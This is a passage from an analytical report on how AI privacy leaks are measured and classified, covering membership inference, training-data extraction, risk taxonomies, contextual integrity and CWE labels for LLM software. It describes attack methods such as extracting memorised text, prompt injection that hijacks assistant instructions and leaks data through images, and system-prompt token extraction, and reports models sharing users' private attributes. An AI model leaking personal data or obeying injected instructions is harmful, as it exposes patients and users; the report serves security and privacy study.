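Results again varied widely around the average. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack caught 52 percent of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5 percent of full scientific papers. Among papers that appeared eight times in the training data, it caught 79 percent. That figure is rough because it comes from only about 100 pairs, but it suggests that a patient whose details recur in many letters is at greater risk than one who appears once.

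It was much easier to detect that the model had trained on a whole collection. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A hospital could therefore find good evidence that a company had used its letters, even if the hospital couldn't tell which ones, provided it had similar letters that the company had definitely not used.

### Testing for the exact text

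Training data extraction goes further than membership inference, because the attacker gets the text itself. The usual test splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) counts the suffix as extracted if the model produces it exactly after receiving the prefix:

model(prefix) = suffix

Researchers commonly use 50 tokens for each part, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). That is a little under 40 words of English.

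Suppose a model's training data contained this short, invented record: "Ines Okafor, seen on 14 March after a second blackout, takes apixaban, 5 mg twice daily, and has not told her employer." A tester gives the model everything up to "blackout" and compares the model's continuation with the rest of the record.

| The model's continuation | Result of the test | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| takes apixaban, 5 mg twice daily, and has not told her employer | Extracted | The drug, the dose and the secret |
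| is on apixaban, which she is hiding from the company she works for | Not extracted | The drug and the secret |
| takes warfarin and will return in June | Not extracted | Nothing true |

The test misses the second continuation, although it would upset Okafor about as much as the first. Some researchers allow a few tokens to differ, but their tests would still miss a free paraphrase like this one.

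The test can also produce the opposite error. If the tester had stopped after "apixaban", the model might well have continued with "5 mg twice daily" because that is a common dose, even if it had never seen Okafor's record.

The result can also vary between attempts, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out a version of the test that allows for this. If the model produces the exact suffix with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

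1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 percent, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A clinic that tries the prefix once and sees no disclosure therefore has little evidence that an attacker would fail.

### How much text models have memorised

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct continuation is just a good guess. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a larger model in the same family, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. They compared these with 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training data ended, which the model should not have been able to memorise.

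With suffixes of ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages exactly. Judging by the comparison passages, predictability alone would produce a rate of 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be false positives. With suffixes of 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent. Longer suffixes therefore give much better evidence of memorisation, but much of the text that matters to people is short. A phone number may be only a few tokens long, so a tester would need to compare it with similar numbers that were not in the training data.

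Cooper and colleagues also found that a model can memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author as the comparison. They found from the probabilities that the model had memorised 68.5 percent of the book, but that an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably extract only 12.3 percent word for word. Extracting the least likely memorised passages at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They therefore propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if an attacker could obtain it with a realistic number of queries.

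Commercial models can reproduce long texts too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting some entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. This is strong evidence that extraction is possible outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence that a clinic's letters could be extracted, because famous books probably appear in training data many times, at least in quotations.

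### Revealing that a record was used without revealing its content

A valid extraction also shows that the text was in the training data, because a model cannot have memorised a text it was not trained on. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) therefore describes membership inference as the most general form of leakage and extraction as a stronger attack. But someone may be able to tell that a record was in the training data even though the model will practically never reproduce it.

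Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-based models, with up to a billion parameters, on random selections of web text. For one of these models, they took the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were. They then tried to extract those 713 passages by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each and measuring the probability that it would produce the next 50. None had a meaningful chance of appearing, and even the easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

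These models were small. The attack's guess about any one passage was also far from certain, since 287 of its most confident guesses were wrong even though half of all the candidates were members. Still, the result shows that a model can reveal information about membership without revealing the text.

This is possible because the two attacks need very different probabilities. Suppose training raises the probability that a model writes Okafor's full record from one in 10^60 to one in 10^50. Someone with a good comparison model might detect this ten-billion-fold increase, but the record is still so unlikely that nobody will ever see the model write it.

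The attacker in this case already has the record, so the harm depends on what else was in the training data. If the model was trained on a broad collection of web pages, finding out that it included a certain page reveals little about anyone's health. But if a hospital trained the model only on the records of patients with a rare disease, an attacker with just Okafor's name, address and blood test could learn her diagnosis, even if the blood test did not show it.

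A definition of disclosure limited to sensitive text in a model's output would miss this attack. The attacker might submit the record and receive a list of probabilities, so a filter that searched the reply for names and diagnoses would find nothing. OWASP's 2025 definition refers to exposure through the application's output, and could cover the case only if a list of probabilities counts as exposing personal data. The 2026 edition helps by naming log-probabilities as a possible channel, but it still describes the exposure of data, whereas this attack reveals a fact about the data, that the hospital used Okafor's record.

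NIST's category fits better because it depends on what the attacker learns rather than on what the model writes. It also suggests different precautions. A hospital can withhold the probabilities from users, which Vassilev and colleagues list as a way to make attacks harder. It can also test for membership inference separately from extraction, because a model trained on rare-disease patients could pass every extraction test and still reveal who some of those patients are.

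## Disclosure as a harm to people in AI risk taxonomies

Neither MITRE's catalogue of attacks nor NIST's has a category for accidental leaks, such as the one in which a father learned of his daughter's appointment. Three other schemes classify risks by their consequences, so they can include a leak no matter who caused it. They are the MIT AI Risk Repository, the AILuminate hazard list, and the generative AI edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as AI 600-1 or the Generative AI Profile.

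MIT and NIST list risks. AILuminate lists hazards, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues define in *AILUMINATE* (2025) as potential sources of harm. None of the three classifies harm that somebody has already suffered. If a chatbot prints someone's bank details during a test, that is a hazard even if the tester deletes them at once.

The AILuminate definitions quoted here come from version 1.0. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the current assessment standard, version 1.4, keeps the same hazard taxonomy but scores responses differently.

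| Scheme | Version | Main categories for leaks | What else is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Version 4, December 2025 | Privacy & Security | Discrimination & Toxicity; Misinformation; Malicious Actors; Human-Computer Interaction; Socioeconomic & Environmental; AI System Safety, Failures, & Limitations |
| NIST AI 600-1 | July 2024 | Data Privacy; Information Security; Intellectual Property | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; Confabulation; Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content; Environmental Impacts; Harmful Bias or Homogenization; Human-AI Configuration; Information Integrity; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content; Value Chain and Component Integration |
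| AILuminate | Standard version 1.4, 2026 | Privacy | Child Sexual Exploitation; Defamation; Hate; Indiscriminate Weapons; Intellectual Property; Nonviolent Crimes; Sex-Related Crimes; Sexual Content; Specialized Advice; Suicide & Self-Harm; Violent Crimes |

### MIT's privacy category and its causal codes

The MIT AI Risk Initiative divides Privacy & Security into two subdomains. Subdomain 2.1, "Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information", covers AI systems that memorise and leak personal data or infer private information about people without their consent. It also covers "unexpected or unauthorized sharing", which can help identity thieves or cause a company to lose confidential intellectual property. Subdomain 2.2 covers security vulnerabilities and attacks, including those that lead to data breaches.

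The daughter's case fits 2.1 alone. A chat database that anyone can open without a login fits 2.2 because the missing login is a security flaw, and 2.1 because strangers can read the chats. A search of 2.1 would miss some related risks that are in other domains. Surveillance is under Malicious Actors, and exploiting users' trust in a chatbot to harvest their personal information is under Human-Computer Interaction.

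MIT records causes separately, with three codes for each risk. The entity code shows whether an AI system or a human caused it, the intent code shows whether the outcome was expected, and the timing code shows whether it arose before or after deployment. The daughter's case would be coded as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. If someone planted text in a booking note to steal the diary, that would be human, intentional and post-deployment. Both could still go under 2.1, so a team could count all its leaks together and then separate the attacks from the accidents.

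The codes work less well when the events behind a leak are spread over time. Suppose a developer trains a model on patients' letters without removing the names, and a year later the model repeats one of the letters. A human made the mistake before deployment, but the AI revealed the letter afterwards. MIT has an "Other" code for ambiguous cases, which is accurate here but doesn't identify whose practices need to change.

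The intent code also describes a risk in general, so it may not fit every incident that follows from that risk. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MIT's records, lists "Inference of private information" with the codes AI, unintentional and post-deployment, but also links it to 13 attack techniques. An attacker can deliberately provoke such an inference, even if models may usually make them unintentionally.

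### One leak under several NIST risks

NIST defines Data Privacy as impacts due to "leakage and unauthorized use, disclosure, or de-anonymization" of personal or sensitive data, such as biometric, health and location data. De-anonymization means identifying the person behind an anonymous record. Information Security covers AI that makes hacking easier and attacks on AI systems, including attacks on the confidentiality of training data, code and model weights. Intellectual Property covers copying protected works and exposing trade secrets.

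NIST names some of its twelve risks after an outcome and others after the source of the problem or the thing at risk, so the categories overlap. It discusses theft through indirect prompt injection under Information Security, but if the stolen data is the clinic's diary, the patients' loss belongs under Data Privacy. Memorisation also falls under two categories, since a model that repeats a patient's letter creates a privacy risk and one that repeats a novel may infringe copyright.

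NIST also suggests grouping the twelve risks into technical failures, human misuse, and effects on society. Data Privacy is the only risk in all three groups. This makes sense because a model can leak personal data on its own, a person can trick it into doing so, and the mass collection of such data affects people who have never used a chatbot.

### AILuminate's narrower definition

AILuminate's privacy category is much narrower because it is part of a safety benchmark, which MLCommons limits to hazards that arise directly from the content of a single reply. Under Privacy, a reply is unacceptable if it contains "sensitive, non-public personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital, or financial security". The examples are home and IP addresses, login credentials, and bank or credit card details. Publicly available information about a person is acceptable.

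Health is missing from those examples, and the definition does not obviously include it. If the assistant quoted a neighbour's referral letter, disclosing the address would count as a violation, but disclosing the diagnosis might not, because knowing that someone has a heart condition does not usually make it easier to steal from them. The list's health category, under Specialized Advice, covers medical advice given without a disclaimer. A clinic should therefore not treat a good AILuminate privacy grade as evidence that a model will keep diagnoses confidential.

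Under version 1.4, reviewers score "enablement" from 0 to 2. For most hazards, a 2 means the reply gives practical help with a harmful act. For privacy, as Maple and colleagues explain, the personal data can itself be the harmful content, so a reply that discloses it can score 2 without including any instructions. A reply that scores 2 is a violation, regardless of the intent behind it or the user's motive.

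The definition therefore includes accidental leaks, but the prompts are poorly suited to finding them. Ghosh and colleagues describe two types of simulated user, each of which may be malicious or vulnerable. One asks directly for something hazardous, and the other adds a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A father who asks about his own scan fits neither type. A general-purpose chatbot that receives one message also has no access to a family account, so it can't leak the daughter's appointment.

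### Inferring a fact that nobody stored

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's AI assistant about folic acid and then about morning sickness, and the assistant writes "patient is pregnant" in the notes it shares with the front desk. The receptionist now knows something the patient had told nobody. The assistant didn't leak this in the usual sense, because it wasn't in her record.

NIST's attack taxonomy uses "inference" for working out facts about training data. Here the word means working out a fact about a person, even if that person's data was not in the training set. One of the MIT database's records, republished by PromptRiskDB, describes how a model can do this from correlations in data about other people. The model may correctly guess a user's sexual orientation, income or religion from what the user types. A model can also use the background of a photograph to work out where someone took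 it.

The usual protections do little to stop a clinic's assistant from guessing at a patient's health. Deleting the patient's old records would not help, because the assistant learned from millions of other people that these questions tend to go together. Differential privacy would not help either, since it leaves general patterns intact. The clinic could instead restrict the assistant's behaviour by forbidding it to write down such guesses.

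MIT and NIST both include correct inferences in their privacy categories, but they differ on wrong ones. MIT's subdomain covers only "correctly inferring", so a false guess would have to go elsewhere, perhaps under false or misleading information. NIST notes that even an inaccurate inference can hurt someone. MIT's rule makes disclosures easier to count, because a false statement discloses nothing, but NIST's is closer to the patient's experience. If a manager hears that the patient is pregnant and promotes someone else, she has lost the promotion even if the claim is false.

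AILuminate assesses the content of a reply, regardless of its source. Revealing a person's home address would therefore violate the privacy rule whether the model deduced or memorised it. Revealing a pregnancy that the model deduced probably would not, for the same reason that leaking a diagnosis might not.

### Losing control over one's data

A patient can also lose control of personal data before anyone new sees it. If the clinic's supplier trains a later model on the question about blood thinners, perhaps no human will read that question again. But the patient asked it to get through a heart scan safely, and had no say in its use for training.

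NIST counts training on personal data as a privacy risk and says it can conflict with widely accepted principles, including transparency, consent, and stating why data is collected. Most model developers do not disclose their specific data sources, so people often can't find out whether a model was trained on their data. IAPP's *Shaping the future*, a taxonomy from an association of privacy professionals, has separate terms for using data for a purpose other than the original one ("secondary use") and failing to inform people or give them control ("exclusion"). MIT's word "obtaining" could also cover data that a company should never have collected.

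Security lists are usually written from the organisation's point of view. OWASP's data security list has an entry for staff who send data to unapproved AI tools, but it would not cover a clinic that had approved the tool and signed the contract, where everyone with access is authorised and only the patient objects.

This breadth makes the privacy categories a poor measure of disclosure. Training a model on a patient's question without consent is a privacy problem, but it becomes a disclosure only if the information reaches someone who isn't entitled to it. A hospital that counted everything under MIT's 2.1 as a leak would overstate the number of leaks.

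### Trade secrets, passwords and system prompts

The same three schemes classify company or machine secrets much less clearly. The table applies their definitions to five kinds of data.

| What gets out | MIT | NIST AI 600-1 | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's trade secret | 2.1, as confidential intellectual property | Intellectual Property | Perhaps Intellectual Property, which doesn't mention trade secrets |
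| A patient's password | 2.1, since it could assist identity theft | Data Privacy, as sensitive data | Privacy |
| The key that connects the assistant to the booking system | 2.2, if it allows unauthorised access | Information Security is closest | No clear category |
| The system prompt | 2.1 if it is confidential, otherwise perhaps 2.2 | Information Security is closest | No category |
| The model's weights | 2.1 or 2.2 | Information Security | No category |

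NIST includes trade secrets in its short definition of the Intellectual Property risk, but its longer discussion of that risk is about copyright and the imitation of people's likenesses or voices. Someone who read only the discussion could easily conclude that NIST had left out trade secrets.

AILuminate's privacy category covers personal information, so it treats a patient's password differently from the clinic's booking key, which belongs to a program. A tester applying the definition literally would pass a reply that revealed the key, even though it could do far more damage than one patient's password if it opens the whole diary. Prompts are also a gap in MLCommons's security work. Maple and colleagues' jailbreak benchmark tests whether a disguised request can get past a model's safeguards, but it excludes the extraction of system prompts.

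These gaps are reasonable in lists of harms to people. A stolen system prompt may hurt nobody, and if it leads to the theft of patients' records, that theft has its own category. But a company that used one of these lists as its only checklist would probably discover a theft of passwords later than a theft of diagnoses, or not at all.

### Contextual integrity

All three schemes need a way to decide which information is private. AILuminate gives a short list of examples. NIST also gives examples, but adds in a footnote that what counts as sensitive "can be highly contextual". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) sets out a theory of what that context consists of.

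On Nissenbaum's account, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it, not that it stays secret. Patients tell doctors things they would not tell a bank, and they expect doctors to pass some of them on to other doctors. A flow that breaks these norms violates privacy, even if the information is fairly dull or many people already know it.

Five parameters describe an information flow: the subject of the information, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The subject, sender and recipient are people or organisations. The transmission principle is the terms on which the information moves, such as in confidence, with consent or because a law requires it.

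Suppose the clinic's assistant sends the sentence "Ines Okafor had a second blackout on 14 March" to two people.

| Parameter | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Okafor | Okafor |
| Sender | The clinic's assistant | The clinic's assistant |
| Recipient | Her cardiologist | Her employer |
| Type of information | A medical symptom | A medical symptom |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | In reply to a question about her absence, without her consent |

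The first message is good care and the second is a serious breach, although the words are identical. Whether a disclosure is acceptable also depends on more than who receives it. The message to Okafor's employer would be fine if she had asked the clinic to explain her absence, and the message to the cardiologist would be wrong if he were merely curious about a neighbour.

A definition based on data type can't distinguish between the two messages, because both contain health information. Blocking health information would stop both, and her cardiologist might then prescribe the wrong treatment. A filter that looked only for addresses and bank details would let both through.

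Authorisation is a better test, because the cardiologist has permission to see Okafor's record and the employer does not, so a simple access check gives the right answer. But the check depends on someone having set the permissions well. If the clinic sold the employer a service that showed why each member of staff had missed work, the employer would be an authorised user and the check would pass. The father was also an authorised user of the family's account, so an administrator could reasonably say that the system worked as designed, although the daughter could still reasonably object to that design.

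Contextual integrity also explains why inference is sometimes harmless. A midwife who guesses from a patient's questions that the patient is pregnant is doing her job, but putting that guess in the front desk's notes is a different flow because it reaches a different recipient. The same theory explains what is wrong with collecting scattered public facts about someone into one profile, which IAPP calls "aggregation". Nobody shared those facts on the understanding that a stranger would read them together.

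### Whether norms are clear enough to test

One objection is that norms are too vague for testing. A tester needs to mark each reply as a pass or a fail, and people disagree about what is appropriate. Whether the assistant should tell a mother that her 15-year-old has booked an appointment depends on the country, the family and the reason for the visit. New technology makes agreement harder, because people have had only a few years to form expectations about what a chatbot should do with what they tell it. Norms can also be bad. Employers in a town might routinely hear about their workers' illnesses, but a clinic should not enforce that norm.

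A definition with a list of examples does not avoid these difficulties. When nine reviewers independently marked 40 replies for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, their reliability score was 0.88 on whether a reply was a violation, but only 0.63 on enablement, the only score the standard uses for privacy. The replies covered many hazards and came from disguised prompts, so they were probably harder to judge than most. Still, the reviewers often disagreed even with a written standard and a three-point scale.

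Researchers have turned contextual integrity into tests by choosing cases where the answer is fairly clear. In *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah and colleagues tested whether models with long-term memory share the right facts for each task. They invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each and gave the models various tasks to do for them. An attribute could be essential for one task and inappropriate for another, as Okafor's blackout belongs in a message to her cardiologist but not in one to her employer.

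Some models inappropriately shared up to 69 percent of attributes, and models that leaked less tended to do the tasks less well. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, inappropriately shared 0.1 percent after one task, but 9.6 percent over 40 tasks. When the researchers ran the same prompt five times, the figure reached 25.1 percent because the model leaked different attributes on different attempts. Telling models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem, as they tended to share everything or nothing.

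The users were invented and newer models may well do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a clinic's assistant would leak data today. The pattern is more useful, since it shows that a test with one message per conversation, like AILuminate's, would have measured GPT-5 near its best. The researchers also measured whether each task succeeded, so a model could not get a good result simply by refusing to share anything, as a filter on health information would do in Okafor's case.

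A clinic could write a similar test using the five parameters as a template. Staff and patients would judge a set of possible messages, and the clinic would use the ones they agreed on as test cases. The clinic would need to decide the disputed ones, such as the 15-year-old's appointment, before anyone could test whether the assistant follows its decision.

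## Disclosure as a software weakness in CWE and security advisories

The lists from MIT, NIST and MLCommons start from what can happen to people, whereas CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, starts from the mistake in a product that lets it happen, such as the missing permission check at the clinic. CWE therefore applies to accidents as well as attacks.

### How a vulnerability record refers to CWE

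A CVE record has a field for the CWE entries that describe the type of mistake behind the vulnerability. For example, CVE-2024-3303 concerns GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track bugs. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a bug report or task that only some users may read. According to GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page from a public vulnerability database, the record cites CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for badly constructed prompts. The leak appears only in the written description, so a search for CVE records that cite CWE entries about sensitive information would miss it.

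A record can cite more than one weakness. In Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, an attacker could hide prompt files in a code repository. When a user opened the repository, the files replaced the AI's instructions, and data could then leak through an image in a reply. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces the record, which cites CWE-1427 and CWE-829 (including functionality from an untrusted source). Both labels describe how the attacker got in, not the data disclosure that could follow.

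### CWE-200 and the entries beneath it

CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor", is the entry that sounds most like OWASP's disclosure category. It applies when a product exposes sensitive information to someone not explicitly authorised to have it. MITRE's *CWE-200* includes health records, personal messages, business secrets and a product's own code, as well as indirect information, such as a difference between two internal operations that an outsider can observe. The people with an interest in the information may include some who have never used the product, such as a neighbour whose letter the clinic's assistant shows to someone else.

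MITRE arranges weaknesses by how specific they are. CWE-200 is a "class", which is fairly abstract, and the entries beneath it are "base" weaknesses, which are specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent them. Version 4.20 has eleven entries directly beneath CWE-200. The table applies five of them to the clinic, along with CWE-532, which is under CWE-200 in a simplified version of the hierarchy.

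| Entry | An example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| CWE-201 Insertion of Sensitive Information Into Sent Data | The booking tool sends the whole diary when the assistant needs only the free slots |
| CWE-203 Observable Discrepancy | A search page shows that three hidden documents match a person's name |
| CWE-209 Generation of Error Message Containing Sensitive Information | A failed booking displays the database password |
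| CWE-213 Exposure of Sensitive Information Due to Incompatible Policies | The family account shows a father his daughter's appointment, which the developer allowed but the daughter did not expect |
| CWE-532 Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File | The service copies patients' questions into its logs |
| CWE-538 Insertion of Sensitive Information into Externally-Accessible File or Directory | The service saves conversations in a public folder |

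CWE-213 is a surprisingly good fit for the daughter's case, because it doesn't require an attacker or even a malfunction.

### Why MITRE discourages people from citing CWE-200

MITRE marks CWE-200 as "discouraged" for labelling real vulnerabilities because a loss of confidentiality is "a technical impact - not a root cause error", and more than 400 CWE entries can lead to one. In an out-of-bounds read, for example, a program reads past the end of its intended memory and may return whatever is stored next. That data might include a password, but the programmer's mistake was in handling memory. MITRE therefore tells people to cite the mistake that caused the disclosure. Its suggested alternatives include improper authorization, improper authentication and insecure permissions.

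By this rule, the neighbour's letter belongs under missing authorization (CWE-862), and a chat database that anyone can open without a login belongs under missing authentication (CWE-306). CWE-200 and the entries beneath it are for mistakes in how a product manages, stores, transfers or cleanses sensitive information. A developer makes this kind of mistake by training a model on patients' letters without removing the names. The model could later repeat one of the names even if every permission check worked.

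People still use the label despite the warning. GCVE's *Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor*, which includes MITRE's guidance from version 5.0, counts 16,484 vulnerability records that cite CWE-200. Some are many years old, but one from July 2026 concerns JS Help Desk, a WordPress plugin. The plugin let any logged-in user read everyone else's support tickets because it didn't check whether that user was allowed to. This is almost exactly MITRE's definition of missing authorization, yet the record cites only CWE-200.

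CWE-200 is also on MITRE's 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. For that edition, MITRE stopped converting records to a smaller set of weaknesses and counted the labels people had chosen, so CWE-200's place partly reflects a labelling habit that MITRE is trying to change.

CWE-200 is a reasonable temporary label when the person reporting a disclosure can't see the code, provided somebody replaces it once they find the underlying mistake. For example, an outsider who receives a stranger's support ticket can see the result but not the code, and guessing at the cause could send the developer to the wrong place.

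### The entries for generative AI

In April 2026, MITRE gathered 17 weaknesses into a collection for AI products. According to MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, thirteen are general weaknesses that often appear in software that uses AI, and four are specific to AI:

| Entry | The mistake |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A system that recognises images or sounds does not properly handle inputs that someone has altered to fool it |
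| CWE-1426 | A product does not adequately check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts in a way that stops the model from telling users' input from the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | A product runs a generative model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

MITRE (2025) added CWE-1434, the newest of the four, in version 4.18 that September. The collection includes missing authorization and CWE-250, running software with unnecessary privileges, but not CWE-200. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name for CWE-250.

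CWE-1426 is the only one of the four whose definition mentions privacy. It applies if the clinic's assistant quotes the neighbour's letter and no software checks the reply. However, someone could describe almost any leak through an answer as a failure to check it, which would make this entry as vague as CWE-200. Missing authorization is a more useful label for this leak because it leads the developer to stop the search from fetching the letter.

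CWE-1427 has a similar problem, as one of MITRE's examples shows. A developer puts a secret token in the system prompt of a joke-telling assistant, which reveals the token when a user asks it to repeat what it knows about the secret. MITRE suggests adding an instruction to refuse such requests and says that this significantly reduces the risk. But the improved prompt doesn't contain the token, so the example doesn't show that the instruction would protect it. MITRE's next suggestion, to keep secrets out of the prompt altogether, is much better.

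This example probably does not belong under CWE-1427. The code passes the user's message separately from the system prompt, and the user simply asks for the secret token. The mistake was to put the token where the model could repeat it. In its guidance for the entry, MITRE warns that a different CWE may be needed when the main problem is the accidental insertion of sensitive information, or when a prompt includes third-party material that the developer should not have trusted.

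As of CWE version 4.20, MITRE acknowledged that it was still hard to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible, partly because much of the research is about attacks. For example, "prompt injection" is the name of an attack that several different mistakes can allow.

### Two annotators and 100 advisories

GitHub's security advisories for open-source software list the affected packages, versions, severity and CWE entries, but have no field to show whether a language model was involved. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj et al., 2026) searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". The search returned 295 advisories about 133 packages.

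A keyword can appear in an advisory for software that has little to do with LLMs, so the researchers read about each package. They judged that 84 packages existed mainly to provide LLM functions, 16 were common supporting tools such as vector databases, and 33 were essentially unrelated. They then drew a random sample of 100 advisories from the 260 about packages in the first two groups. Two annotators independently assigned each advisory one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list, or a "miscellaneous" label if none fitted.

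The annotators' agreement was 0.76 by Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 advisories involves disclosure. Both say yes to 12 and no to 82, and each says yes to three that the other rejects, so they agree on 94 percent. Each said yes 15 times and no 85 times, and random answers in those proportions would agree 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.76.

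In this invented example, at least one annotator identified disclosure in 18 advisories, but the annotators agreed on only 12 of them. A kappa of 0.76 is good for this kind of work, but annotators can still disagree often about a fairly rare category. Shifat and colleagues also report 0.95 on a second measure of agreement, Gwet's AC1. Both scores cover the whole exercise, so it is unclear whether disclosure was easier or harder to recognise than the other categories. The annotators settled their differences by discussion before counting the results.

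| OWASP 2025 category | Advisories | Also labelled as disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 | 8 |
| Excessive Agency | 20 | 4 |
| Prompt Injection | 18 | 5 |
| **Sensitive Information Disclosure** | **17** | |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 | 2 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 | 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 | 0 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 | 0 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 0 | 0 |
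| Misinformation | 0 | 0 |

Thirty-seven advisories had multiple labels. Seventeen advisories involved disclosure, but the overlaps between disclosure and other labels add up to 20 because an advisory with disclosure and two other labels counts twice. The exact number of disclosure advisories with no other label therefore can't be calculated from these figures, but it is at most nine, since eight of the 17 were also labeled as supply chain risks.

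Twelve of the 17 disclosures did not have the prompt injection label, so most leaks in this sample did not depend on tricking a model. A team that tested only for prompt injection would probably miss many like them. Prompt injection was the third most common category here, but it ranked no higher than eleventh in OWASP's incident data. The samples differ too much to compare directly, but this is what one would expect if injections are classified by their results when each incident gets only one label.

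The 44 supply chain labels require some caution to interpret because every advisory in the sample is about a package that other developers may build into their own products. Someone could describe almost any of these advisories as a supply chain risk. The annotators evidently used a narrower test, since they left the label off 56 advisories, but a sample of incidents at hospitals or banks would probably contain a smaller share of supply chain risks.

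### What advisories leave out

None of the 100 advisories received the system prompt leakage label. Shifat and colleagues suggest that this may be due to what people report, so it doesn't show that system prompts rarely leak. Developers use advisories to find out which versions of a package have a flaw so that they can update it. If a patient persuades a clinic's assistant to recite its instructions, the clinic can quickly rewrite the prompt, and other users of the package have no update to install.

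The same is true of many other leaks. A model that repeats a patient's letter may be running on software with no faults. An employee who pastes source code into a chatbot has not revealed a bug in the chatbot. A company that runs its own private service can fix a missing permission check without reporting it to GitHub. The 17 disclosures, like many of the records behind OWASP's ranking, are flaws that may never have exposed any data.

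Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are another source of these records. GitLab's record of the leaked private issue links to a report on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes. That leak was easy to define as a vulnerability because the attacker had no right to read the issue, the fault affected particular versions, and GitLab could release new versions without it. Huntr, a bounty platform for AI, also lists open-source components as targets. It is less clear where someone would report a model that sometimes recites a stranger's phone number, since there may be no faulty component to name.

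### Whether language models create new weaknesses

Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new kind of code-level weakness in LLM software. The 295 advisories cited 99 different CWE entries, and code injection was the most common, with 24 citations. Command injection and unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data it should not trust, had 22 each, and all three weaknesses are much older than LLMs.

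None of the ten most common entries is CWE-200 or one of its children, but several can let an attacker read data. One example is SQL injection, in which the attacker's input changes a database query. Among the 100 labelled advisories, no CWE entry appeared with disclosure more than three times. This supports MITRE's view that disclosure is a result with many causes.

However, counting CWE labels is a poor way to find new weaknesses, because people can only choose labels that already exist, and they may choose a broad one. MITRE places CWE-1427, its entry for LLM prompts, under command injection (CWE-77). Five of the 18 prompt injection advisories cited CWE-77, so in a table of weaknesses they would look like ordinary command injection even if the mistake was in how the software built its prompts.

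In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) looked at the exploits instead. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr. Five researchers examined each one to decide whether an attacker needed the model to do something, such as write code or choose a tool. They found 41 such cases, and another 75 vulnerabilities in LLM software where the model played no part. They left out cases with too little evidence, so 41 is probably an undercount.

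| What the model does in the exploit | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Writes code or an expression that the software runs | 20 |
| Writes a database query that the software runs | 7 |
| Chooses a tool or the details of an action | 7 |
| Writes text or page content that the software displays unsafely | 4 |
| Writes output that other software misreads or acts on | 3 |

Leaks could occur in any of these groups. A query could return every patient's record, a tool could email a private diary to a stranger, and an image in a reply could send a diagnosis to an attacker's server. The study doesn't report how many of the 41 leaked data, so it can't show how often disclosure involves a model.

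About two-thirds of the 41 fell under four injection weaknesses, a much higher concentration than in the other software. Just over half were rated critical, a larger share than in the comparison groups, although the paper's abstract and main text give different sizes for the gap.

Ma and colleagues call these a new type of vulnerability, which is mostly consistent with Shifat and colleagues' result. If a service runs whatever code its model generates, the programmer has made the old mistake of running untrusted text, but the attacker supplies that text in a new way, by prompting the model to generate it. A CWE label identifies the mistake but not the model's part in it, so both studies conclude that CWE alone is not enough for LLM software.

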